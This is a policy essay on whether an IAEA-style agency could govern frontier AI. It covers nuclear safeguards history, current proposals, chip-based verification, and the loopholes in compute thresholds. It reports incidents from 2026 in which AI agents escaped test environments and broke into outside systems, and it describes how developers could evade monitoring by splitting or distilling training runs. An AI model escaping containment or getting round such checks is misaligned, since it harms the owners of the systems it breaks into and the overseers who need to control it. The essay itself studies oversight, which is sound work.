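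Najafi is right that the attacks ended the monitoring of the declared stockpile. But his claim about the last gram does not cover the undeclared sites, and the Board had found Iran in non-compliance over those sites before the attacks. Grossi says that attacks on nuclear facilities should never happen but do not cancel Iran's obligations. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, he also rejects the idea that danger makes inspection impossible, since his staff work near the front line in Ukraine. Iran could at least send the special report that its safeguards agreement requires after such an event, but it had not done so by September.

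The attacks on Iran's nuclear plants may make other governments more reluctant to accept inspectors. The Soviet Union had a similar fear in 1946, that openness would help an enemy plan a preventive strike. Israel and the United States have their own intelligence services and may not have needed the IAEA's information to find the plants. Even so, a government deciding whether to declare a sensitive site now has to consider that Iran's declared sites were still attacked.

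### The rest of the nuclear regime complex

The IAEA is one part of a nuclear regime complex. India's nuclear test in 1974 led the main exporters to set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members, now 48, agree on what they may sell and on what conditions. After the discoveries in Iraq, the members extended controls to equipment with both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses and agreed to require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear material. The group has no inspectors and relies on the IAEA's, which is a clear case of what Pratt calls deference.

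The Nuclear Suppliers Group relaxes its export rules under political pressure. In 2008 the United States persuaded the group to exempt India, which still keeps part of its nuclear programme outside safeguards. Smugglers have also evaded these rules. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through companies in several countries. The Security Council responded in 2004 by requiring all states to control such exports and outlaw private trafficking in weapons of mass destruction.

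Security guarantees reduce the demand for nuclear weapons. Japan, South Korea and Germany could probably all build a bomb, but the United States has promised to defend them. The United States also used its influence to stop secret weapons programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. Weaker promises may increase the demand for weapons. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s after Russia, the United States and Britain gave it security assurances. Russia has since invaded it twice.

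Nine countries have nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 in the 1970s. Nobody can say how much of the difference is due to inspectors, because alliances, the cost of a bomb and the fear of a neighbour's response also discouraged states from building one. The clearest evidence for inspection comes from states that wanted others to believe they had no nuclear weapons. South Africa secretly built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the NPT in 1991. The IAEA then examined years of production records to check that no material was missing, and other governments accepted the result. Argentina and Brazil, once rivals whose nuclear programmes had raised suspicion, created a joint agency in 1991 to inspect each other and then let the IAEA inspect as well.

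The IAEA was never responsible for controlling the arms race between the superpowers. Starting in 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles and warheads through bilateral treaties, and they used their own satellites, and later their own inspectors, to check compliance. The last of these treaties, New START, expired in February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without any binding limit on their size. This fits the loosening of nuclear arms control that Eilstrup-Sangiovanni described.

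## What would an "IAEA for AI" do, and who wants one?

The phrase "IAEA for AI" covers at least five jobs: setting safety standards, inspecting, sharing the benefits of AI, calling states together when models reach a danger threshold, and holding a monopoly on the most dangerous work. Many politicians and scientists have called for such an agency, but few of them want it to do all five. The IAEA sets standards, inspects and shares technology, but it never got the monopoly that the Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed in 1946.

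### Five jobs under one name

Setting standards would be the easiest job for an "IAEA for AI". To write common tests for dangerous models, it would need experts and a way to settle disputes, but it wouldn't have to enter anyone's laboratory.

In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage names access and credibility as the main requirements for inspection. Inspectors with access would know where the largest data centres are. They could check that no chips were missing and that nobody had taken model weights out on a thumb drive, and audit the AI systems against agreed standards. Credibility would require an expert, highly international staff whom nearly all sides trusted to stick to the facts.

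Benefit sharing means giving other countries computing power, training or access to advanced models. It can be ordinary aid, or it can be offered in exchange for a promise, as civilian nuclear help was under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

The IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre is the nearest nuclear counterpart to a danger threshold. Wasil explains that the Centre spreads information quickly in a nuclear crisis and lets countries ask for help. An AI threshold could bring governments together earlier, as soon as a model showed a dangerous ability and before anyone had used that ability.

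Under a monopoly, one international body would do the most dangerous research and everyone else would have to stop. Ian Hogarth, who chaired Britain's AI Safety Institute, has proposed a secure joint laboratory, which he calls the "Island", to do this. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has supported a similar project based on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Wasil points out that a ban on outside research would require a way to find secret projects, so a monopoly would need inspectors too. Hassabis has also cited the IAEA as an example, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), although the IAEA inspects nuclear plants rather than running them.

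### Who has proposed what

In May 2023, OpenAI founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever made one of the best-known proposals, for an international authority to oversee any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It would inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict the release of models. UN Secretary-General António Guterres also supported an agency like the IAEA that year, as Afina and Lewis noted in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023).

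Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), named after Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace, proposes a bargain among states more than a design for an agency. In Hatz's summary, members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits broadly and jointly restrict non-member states' supply of essential inputs. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a closer model for those restrictions than the IAEA.

In 2024, Emery-Xu and colleagues proposed "NPT+", which would allow a limited spread of advanced AI, with norms for its use and a way of sharing the benefits. Hatz places it among the designs that might need less intrusive monitoring. Emery-Xu and colleagues also revive the Acheson-Lilienthal idea of international control, but acknowledge that it would require states to give up a good deal of sovereignty and has no modern precedent.

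National leaders took up the subject in September 2026, after AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into outside systems. On 21 September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The Finnish page lists leaders and ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, plus the president of the European Commission. The United States, China, Britain and France are not on it. The statement was still open for signature, and a day later *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave the total as 21 countries.

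The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before they deploy a model and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

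This wording does not commit anyone to an inspectorate, since a body could enable verification either by sending inspectors or by approving methods for others to use. Anews, a Turkish news site, reported that Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* went further and described an institution that would set binding standards and carry out checks itself, neither of which the leaders had promised. The leaders also left the capability thresholds for later negotiation, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out, and did not ask for a slowdown.

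In AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (16 September 2026), Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian-Lebanese diplomat nominated by Tonga to succeed Guterres as UN secretary-general, called for AI to be regulated much as nuclear weapons are. In the Lithuanian version of the interview, Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), she called for the United States and China to agree on the technology's future. She did not describe an agency or its powers, so it is hard to place her among the five jobs. Another candidate, Olara Otunnu of Uganda, wanted a special body to oversee the UN's own work on AI, according to TASS's *UN secretary-general candidate proposes creating special body on AI*.

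Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA and was also a candidate for UN Secretary-General, was more sceptical. He told a debate in July that "the diffuse way in which models are developed" made an IAEA for AI difficult, and that he preferred a platform for agreeing on rules of behaviour (Legit.ng's *UN Secretary-General Race* quotes him at more length). Few people know the IAEA's work better, but like every candidate he needed to avoid an American or Chinese veto, and so had a reason not to propose inspectors for American and Chinese laboratories.

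On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, proposed a narrower body. According to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), which relays Reuters, the body would set containment standards to keep models capable of cyberattacks from reaching outside systems. It would also keep a registry of significant security incidents, which should eventually become public. The scientists want developers to keep frontier models physically cut off from external networks at first, under independent oversight.

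At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres asked states to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with "independent and credible oversight" (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). He would start with common safety standards, a system for assessing risks and minimum requirements for oversight (Digi24, *Șeful ONU cere un mecanism internațional pentru controlul riscurilor inteligenței artificiale*). In July he had promised to ask the General Assembly for a Global Fund for AI that would pay for skills, data and affordable computing power (AFP, *World must not let AI 'vibe-code' humanity's future, warns UN chief*, 2026). His term ends in December, so his successor will inherit both plans.

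| Proposal | Standards | Inspection | Sharing benefits | Convening at a threshold | Monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's founders, 2023 | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Chips for Peace, 2024 | National rules | – | Yes | – | – |
| NPT+, 2024 | Norms of use | Less intrusive | Yes | – | – |
| Joint laboratory (Hogarth, Hassabis) | – | To find secret projects | – | – | Yes |
| Finnish-Norwegian call, 2026 | Yes | "Enable verification" | Expertise and evaluation | Yes | – |
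| A-Baki, 2026 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Scientists' letter, 2026 | For containment | Independent oversight | – | – | – |
| Guterres, 2026 | Yes | Independent oversight | Global Fund | – | – |

### Other uses of the nuclear comparison

Researchers have used nuclear history for much more than designing agencies. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from it for AI. Hatz searched two large academic databases, a preprint server and the wider web for nuclear terms such as "arms control" together with "artificial intelligence", then followed up the reference lists of the works found. The review includes works that are mainly about AI risks or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain. It excludes those that did not engage sufficiently with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations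 for AI, or only proposed extending existing agreements to particular military uses.

The 43 works fall into four problem areas. In the first, the early development of a transformative technology, Toby Ord found that Soviet spies had undermined the secrecy of the Manhattan Project. He concluded that an AI laboratory's ideas would leak too, leaving little time for last-minute safety work. The second area is international security and strategy. Stafford and colleagues, for instance, combined a model of the nuclear arms race with a model of patent competition. They found that spending on safety could increase the danger by encouraging rivals to deploy less mature systems sooner.

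The third area is international institutions and agreements, including the IAEA. The fourth is domestic safety regulation, where researchers borrow from the rules for nuclear power stations. One proposal would require developers to show that certain risks stay below a preset limit.

Hatz's main finding is that comparing AI with nuclear technology is useful even without copying a nuclear institution. The comparison supplies concepts such as deterrence, and it makes radical proposals easier to discuss, since governments once seriously considered international ownership of uranium mines. It also helps identify approaches that are likely to fail. Much of the writing on an IAEA for AI serves this last purpose, because most analyses stress the agency's limitations.

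This answers critics who dismiss the comparison merely because uranium and software are different. However, the review's selection rules favoured researchers who had found nuclear history worth studying and excluded many shorter attacks on the analogy, so the review cannot show how widely scholars accept it. A comparison can also help people think about AI without giving any reason to expect a new agency to work.

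### No Hiroshima

Governments founded the IAEA after seeing what nuclear weapons did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but they still disagree about how dangerous AI is. Afina and Lewis argued in 2023 that fear of nuclear war was a key motive for both the IAEA and the NPT, and that there was no hard scientific evidence of an existential risk from AI. They preferred a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research. The UN's scientific panel on AI now does similar work.

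But international control came slowly after Hiroshima. The IAEA opened 12 years after the bombing, and the NPT took 23 years. The shock was evidently not enough to bring about control quickly, though we cannot tell from one case whether governments could have founded the agency without it.

AI has also had smaller shocks. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that the UN's scientific panel called this "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of how people might lose control. The leaders who signed the September statement cited incidents of this kind. But the known damage is tiny compared with that of an atomic bomb. A government review found that the OpenAI agent in the Australian data portal had not reached any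 sensitive personal data.

The London think tank Chatham House thinks a lasting system may emerge only after a crisis, once inaction is clearly worse than cooperation. Waiting for a crisis would be dangerous because some of the damage could be permanent.

Some critics would rather use existing laws than spend years negotiating. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, told cash.ch that the EU and the United States could already enforce their laws against computer attacks and hold developers liable. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has said that its AI Act is enough to deal with rogue systems. Governments could both enforce existing laws and found an agency. Prosecuting a company at home would be quicker, but it would do little about a developer whose own government protected it.

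### No settled bargain

The NPT offered countries something in return for giving up nuclear weapons, but nobody has settled what a country would receive for giving up the most capable AI models.

Countries could give up more by accepting limits on AI than they did by forgoing nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers argues that a country's first nuclear weapon changes its position at once, whereas AI becomes more useful gradually. Most countries could forgo the bomb and still have nuclear power, but a limit on AI capability might also hold back their industry or medicine. If frontier models kept improving, a country that had accepted the limit would give up more each year, and the benefits it had been promised might soon look small.

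Fairness is another difficulty. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, warn that rivals will not accept a plan that locks in one country's lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that any club of technologically advanced states risks deepening global inequality. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted every country to be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms when she hosted the summit there. That goal is hard to reconcile with a promise not to build certain models.

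Chips for Peace and NPT+ both offer shared benefits in response. Many developing countries would also be giving up models they could not build anyway, and Chatham House finds that many of them care more about getting access to AI than about writing their own rules.

Current offers are not yet part of such a bargain. Guterres's fund would support skills, data and computing power, and participants in Barbados proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, but neither plan makes this help conditional on restraint. The countries that matter most to a bargain are those that could soon build their own frontier models, and they would want to know what the United States and China were giving up in return.

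### The Security Council veto

An AI agency modelled on the IAEA would depend on the UN Security Council to punish violators, and the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, could veto any action against themselves or their friends. The nuclear regime has the same weakness, but most of its inspections take place in countries without a veto, while an AI agency would do most of its work in the United States and China.

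Wasil's account of the chemical weapons ban shows how enforcement can fall short. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can send inspectors to a member state at short notice. In 2021 it suspended some of Syria's rights for violating the ban, but the Security Council blocked stricter measures, and Russia promised Syria its support. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian troops had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. Russia lost its seat on the organisation's governing council and faced American sanctions, but the organisation did not conduct an official investigation. A-Baki admitted to AFP that the Security Council's paralysis was a problem, but did not commit to changing which states hold the veto.

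An agency could impose some penalties without the UN Security Council. It could suspend a member's rights, as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons did with Syria, or withhold its help. Members could also refuse to sell chips to a violator or close their markets to its models. These measures would work best against countries that depend on others for AI, and would be least effective against the main suppliers, the United States and China.

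Governments could weaken the veto in advance, as they did in the 2015 Iran deal with a clause for the automatic return of sanctions. But the United States and China would first have to agree to a similar clause for AI, knowing it might be used against them.

### Consent in Washington and Beijing

Chatham House considers enforceable agreements politically untenable at present for both the United States and China. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home, so Chatham House sees no incentive for it to accept treaty limits. China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes.

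The point about the United States is too strong. American law cannot restrain a Chinese laboratory, but a treaty might, and in a prisoner's dilemma both sides gain from mutual restraint. The more likely obstacles are Washington's confidence in its lead and its doubt that Beijing would comply. China's objection applies to a particular kind of inspection. Checks on data centres might provide enough evidence of compliance while revealing less than opening up the models would.

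Secrecy can also hinder cooperation that both sides want. Jeffrey Ding, in another of the works Hatz reviewed, studied American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with Russia and China. Sharing the more complex technologies required close technical work and a high degree of trust, since each side risked exposing sensitive information. American and Chinese engineers could face the same problem if they tried to help each other contain dangerous models.

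Brundage is more hopeful because almost nobody wants AI systems to escape control or make biological weapons easier to build. He thinks governments might agree on minimum safety and security standards and audit everyone who has very large amounts of computing power. Each competitor would then know that the others met at least those standards, and would feel less pressure to abandon caution. The United States and China have since agreed to talk about AI risks and incidents, but have not agreed to admit inspectors.

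Companies may accept outside evaluators before governments do. On 9 November French President Emmanuel Macron announced the Paris Call, which seven companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The signatories support independent evaluation for misuse and loss of control, though a company that invites evaluators can later stop inviting them. The developers also promise ways to shut down their models. Non-sensitive results would go in a public directory. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, said the call lacked teeth.

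Inspectors would need money as well as permission. Britain gave its institute £100 million over two years when it set it up in 2023. Chatham House says the major private laboratories spend more than that in a week.

### When someone breaks the rules

Brundage supports an IAEA for AI and thinks the computing supply chain would be easier to monitor than the nuclear one. But writing about Iran during the bombing, he takes the war as proof that inspectors are not enough. The IAEA had much of the access and credibility he wants for an AI agency, and few people doubted its main conclusions, but it could not decide for governments what to do about a state that seemed to think it might be safer with a bomb.

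He also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors can detect large-scale uranium enrichment much more easily than a decision to build a weapon. The United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had made that decision. An AI agency might track the ten largest data centres but not notice that a company had switched off an important safety feature because it slowed work down.

Inspectors may also have less time to respond to violations in AI than in nuclear weapons. The 2015 deal was meant to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, which left time to negotiate if it broke the limits. Brundage thinks some dangerous changes to an AI system might take only hours or even seconds, though he accepts that the most dangerous activities may take months. He suggests that trusted AI auditors might one day help inspectors keep up, but it is unclear whether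 rival governments would trust the same auditor.

Iran is an imperfect test of Brundage's argument, because the agency's access already had gaps before the war. He thinks the crisis might have been avoided if the 2015 deal, which included both wider access and agreed consequences, had survived. His conclusion still holds for an agency that has only access.

### Which jobs could an agency do now?

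Common standards and a registry of incidents face the fewest political obstacles. They don't require a vote in the Security Council, and governments can take part without opening their laboratories. The United States and China already plan to compare methods of testing models. But if they stayed out of the standards, the standards wouldn't cover most of the leading developers. A registry would contain only the incidents that companies and governments chose to report.

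Convening states when a model crosses a danger threshold is also politically possible, since attending a meeting commits a government to very little. The UN already has a forum, with an informal General Assembly meeting on AI planned for 15 December 2026 and the next Global Dialogue for May 2027. But governments would have to define the threshold, and someone would have to tell them that a model had crossed it. A meeting could help if the danger took months to develop, but it would come too late if the danger took hours, unless governments had already agreed on what to do.

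Sharing the benefits of AI is workable as aid, because poorer countries want it and it needs no inspectors, although donors still have to pay for it. It does not yet work as the basis of a treaty, because there is no agreement on what recipients should give up in return. Assistance with AI could also spread dangerous capabilities, much as civilian nuclear assistance brought India closer to a bomb.

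Inspection is possible only where the inspected government or company agrees. It could still be worthwhile if two rivals wanted to reassure each other, as Argentina and Brazil did with their nuclear programmes. A veto in the UN Security Council would not stop inspectors from publishing what they found. Compulsory inspection of American and Chinese laboratories is unworkable because neither government has accepted it and each could veto UN punishment for refusing.

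A monopoly fares worst because the United States and China would have to hand over their most valuable research at the start, even if the joint laboratory were temporary. Each would also need to be sure that the other had kept nothing back. Wasil suggests that the laboratory would need to last only long enough for researchers to learn how to build advanced AI safely, perhaps 10, 30 or 50 years.

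## Can computing power take the place of uranium?

The IAEA monitors plutonium and enriched uranium because nobody can build a nuclear weapon without one or the other. Under most proposals for AI, inspectors would monitor advanced chips instead. Chips are a reasonable stand-in for the largest AI projects today, but the number needed for a given capability falls every year, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays much the same.

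### Why chips?

Training a model takes data, algorithms and computing power. Data and algorithms can cross a border in seconds, but chips have to be physically transported. In 2024, Girish Sastry and colleagues made the best-known case for regulating AI through its hardware. Ansari (2026) sums up the reasoning in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*: outsiders can detect the buildings and electricity that a large training run needs, suppliers can refuse to sell the chips, and regulators can count the operations.

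The supply chain is also very narrow. As Koopmanschap and Barten explain in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to high-speed memory. Only three firms produce that memory. Governments that controlled these companies could track every new chip from the factory or, in the worst case, stop production.

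### Chips and fissile material

| | Plutonium and highly enriched uranium | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Detectability | Radioactive; particles can stay on surfaces for years | Give off heat and draw power while running, but leave little trace afterwards |
| Civilian use | Limited; most power stations need only low-enriched uranium | The same chips train models and serve customers throughout the economy |
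| Substitutes | None in a nuclear weapon | Older chips, longer training, better algorithms, or learning from another model |
| Copying the product | Every weapon needs its own material | Copying a trained model costs almost nothing |

Chips are easier to account for than the plutonium in a large reprocessing plant, because a chip is either in its rack or missing. But counting chips gives inspectors less evidence of their purpose. Uranium enriched to 90 per cent has few civilian uses, while a rack of chips looks the same whether it is used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. Inspectors would also need to know what the chips had been used for, and that evidence is easier to destroy than traces of nuclear material. In Syria, the IAEA found uranium particles after the government had cleared the site, but a data centre operator who finished a forbidden run and erased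 the logs would leave no similar trace.

The main dispute is whether suppliers can keep chips from those who want them. AI Frontiers, in its 2025 critique of the nuclear comparison, describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that buyers can't get elsewhere. On this view, suppliers lack that control over chips, because smugglers have taken large numbers of them to China and Chinese firms may learn to make their own. Koopmanschap and Barten think the supply chain is unlikely to disperse in the next few years.

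Assessments of China's progress conflict. Ansari cites one that finds Chinese chip-making is generations behind in some key areas and another that finds China's newest chips are close to recent Western designs. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own chips, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre. One site cannot represent a country, but the gap suggests that the suppliers still have considerable leverage. Smuggling doesn't necessarily make chip export controls worthless, since nuclear export controls remained useful even though A. Q. Khan's network evaded them. How much smuggling weakens chip controls depends on how many chips a violator needs.

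Copying is a more serious problem for the analogy. A thief with enough plutonium for one bomb can make only one, but stolen model weights can be copied to as many computers as are available to run them. Controls on chips can prevent someone from training a dangerous model and limit how many copies run at once, but they can do little about weights that have already leaked or that a developer has published.

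### How many chips does a run take?

Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^26 operations to train. NVIDIA's H100, a common AI chip that went on sale in 2022, can do about 10^15 operations a second. In practice it spends much of its time waiting for data, so assume that it works at 40 per cent of that speed for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

chips needed = 10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000) ≈ 29,000

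At roughly $30,000 each, the chips would cost almost $900 million, and they would draw about 29 megawatts of power. A developer willing to take longer could do the same work with 10,000 chips in about 290 days.

If better algorithms cut the computing needed for the same capability to a third every year, then after four years it would have fallen by a factor of 81 (3⁴), and about 360 chips would be enough. They would cost roughly $11 million, which many companies and universities could afford.

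Threefold is close to a widely used estimate. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues calculated from language models of 2012 to 2023 that the computing needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, which is a gain of 2.8 times a year. Their 95 per cent range was 5 to 14 months. Over four years, that makes an enormous difference:

| Time for the computing needed to halve | Gain per year | Chips needed after four years | Time until 10,000 chips are enough |
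|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 2,700 | 21 months |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 450 | 12 months |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 37 | 8 months |

The true uncertainty is wider than this range. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, which is only loosely related to whether they can help someone make a weapon. Their data also predate many current training methods. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested many of the known improvements on small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain, whereas earlier estimates implied about 22,000-fold over the same period. They found that much of the gain appears only at large scale, so a small secret project might benefit less from new algorithms than the table suggests. The starting point of 10^26 is only an illustration, because nobody knows how much computing a dangerous capability requires.

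The IAEA doesn't face this problem with its significant quantity of 8 kg of plutonium. Critics dispute the figure, but physics limits how far better engineering can reduce the amount a weapon needs.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find data centres down to about 10,000 H100s, or 10 megawatts. A site that size needs a row of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look odd beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles a hospital's or a supermarket's. At 100, everything fits into a 12-metre container with an ordinary air conditioner. Power records have the same limitation, since a site with 100 chips uses no more electricity than a mid-sized business, of which there are millions.

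On the middle estimate, a run of 10^26 operations would fall below the 10,000-chip limit in about a year. The limit is uncertain because it rests on one analysis by an independent researcher, whose image classifier found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better. But the estimate assumes that nobody is hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think the largest would be hard to hide.

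Monitoring chips can still be worthwhile, because the largest projects tend to reach new capabilities first. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Inspectors at the largest sites could warn governments that a new capability was coming, perhaps a year or two before anyone could reproduce it in secret. Governments could use that time to repair vulnerable software or prepare for biological attacks. But unlike with plutonium, they could not expect the capability to remain scarce.

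### Compute thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The model's developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's 2025 law on frontier models uses a threshold of 10^26. About 2,900 H100s can reach the EU threshold in 100 days, so satellites might already miss a site large enough to train such a model.

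President Biden's 2023 executive order also set a threshold of 10^26 operations and required cloud companies to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Britain has no threshold, and its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with the developers.

Developers calculate these figures themselves. Ansari finds that none of the three jurisdictions studied, the EU, the United States and Britain, has an independent technical way to check the figures or detect unreported runs.

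Regulators also face pressure both to raise and to lower the thresholds. The computing used for frontier models has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models, including some well behind the frontier. Researchers whom Ansari cites therefore want the EU to raise its figure to 10^26. But to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability, regulators have to lower the threshold as algorithms improve. Each reduction brings in more harmless work, so a regulator with a fixed staff can examine each model less closely.

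A developer can also gain capability without crossing the line. Ansari describes four loopholes identified by Pistillo and Villalobos:

- Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower task, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original computing. EU guidelines generally treat a company that modifies another's model as its new provider only if it uses more than a third of the original amount. California adds a developer's own later training to the total, but that adds little if the fine-tuning is small.
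- Distillation trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. A developer could train a "teacher" above the threshold, never release it, and sell a "student" that falls below.
- Model expansion starts with a small model trained below the threshold and enlarges it afterwards.
- Extra computing at the time of use lets a finished model reason for longer or produce many answers and keep the best. Its abilities can improve although its training total stays the same.

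A developer might also divide a training run among several cloud companies. Training BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, took 5.8 × 10^23 operations, which someone could in principle present as 58 separate jobs of 10^22. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. These models are far smaller than frontier models, and it is unclear whether the method can keep up with them.

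Treaty proposals differ by a factor of a thousand in the amount of computation above which they would ban AI training. Of the four proposals with thresholds that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, two would ban training above 10^27 operations and one above 10^25. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) would ban it above 10^24 and monitor it from 10^22. It would also monitor any cluster larger than 16 H100s, which could reach 10^22 operations in 18 days. This design takes account of improvements in algorithms, but inspectors would have to supervise many ordinary university laboratories.

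### What inspectors could check

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (Baker, 2023) examines how governments checked compliance with three kinds of nuclear agreement to assess whether an AI treaty could be verified. It concludes that checking AI chips need not be harder than the problems arms controllers have already solved, if governments prepare well in advance. Much of that preparation is still unfinished.

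| Proposal | Ready now | Proposed or in development |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registries | Analysis of trade data; video inspection of buyers' sites | A worldwide register covering each chip's whole life; automatic location checks |
| Data-centre inspection | Site visits; power meters; cloud companies' billing records | Proof of what the chips did without exposing secrets |
| On-chip records | Activity counters and signed software, which a determined owner may defeat | Records that show tampering; proof of training; remote off-switches |
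| Whistleblowers and intelligence | Reporting programmes, interviews and national spying, all of uncertain effectiveness | Reliable protection for insiders against their own governments |

#### Chip registries

A registry would record each chip's owner and location from manufacture to disposal. New chips would be fairly easy to register because so few factories make them, but older ones are harder. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. They think researchers could trace much of the rest, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. If these were all as fast as an H100, they could do about 35 runs of 10^26 operations at the same time. These chips are missing mostly because public records are incomplete, and there is no evidence that one owner holds them all. But a treaty body could not rule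 out a secret project until it had traced a large share of them.

The owner might also move a chip after registering it. Under one proposal, the chip would answer coded messages from several dozen servers around the world. Because signals cannot travel faster than light, the delay in each reply limits how far the chip can be from that server. Ansari considers a software version possible in the near term and cites an estimate that it would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

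American officials could use export controls to test verification methods on exported chips before any treaty exists. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes two methods as relatively established, video inspection of data centres and checks on whether a buyer's declared use fits its line of business. Audits of how much computing a cloud company provides to each customer would be new. However, foreign buyers who accept these methods as a condition of sale have less choice than a government joining a treaty.

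#### Data-centre inspection

Inspectors could visit data centres now if governments let them in, but seeing the chips would not tell them which model the chips were training, and operators are unlikely to reveal their code and weights to a rival's inspectors. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) therefore rates rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. Its proposed scheme would put purpose-built monitoring devices in data centres and send the encrypted evidence to a separate centre that both sides had checked. Computers there would report whether a run broke the rules without showing either side the other's secrets.

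AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that governments need not wait, and proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They would have read-only access to messages, code and records of computing jobs, and could question staff. This would need no new technology because developers already keep detailed logs. The article acknowledges that secrets would leak, but argues that this would change little because spies and departing employees already take so many to rivals.

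The two positions differ mainly on whether secrecy is required. Harack and colleagues assume that it is, partly because armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive work. If governments dropped that requirement for commercial laboratories, they could start much sooner, but they would still need a way to handle military data centres. AI Frontiers also points out that American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases. That did not teach either side how to build the other's warheads, but reading a laboratory's code and logs might teach inspectors how to build its systems, which could spread the capability the agreement was supposed to contain.

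#### On-chip records and external monitors

An H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and power, but its designers intended them for finding faults, and an owner can interfere with them. Engineers have proposed adding a second processor in a sealed case to monitor everything that enters and leaves the main chip. It would erase its secret keys if someone opened the case. In another proposal, a developer would save copies of the weights at intervals during training, and inspectors would later rerun a few stretches of the training to check that each copy led to the next.

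Chips that keep secure records are not ready for use between rival governments. Ansari cites an estimate that development will take 18 months to four years, and that another four years will pass before enough data centres have the new chips. By then, better algorithms will have made the older chips, which lack such records, more useful to a violator. Secure records do have one advantage over satellites. They work on each chip separately, so they are as reliable in a cluster of 360 chips as in one of 29,000.

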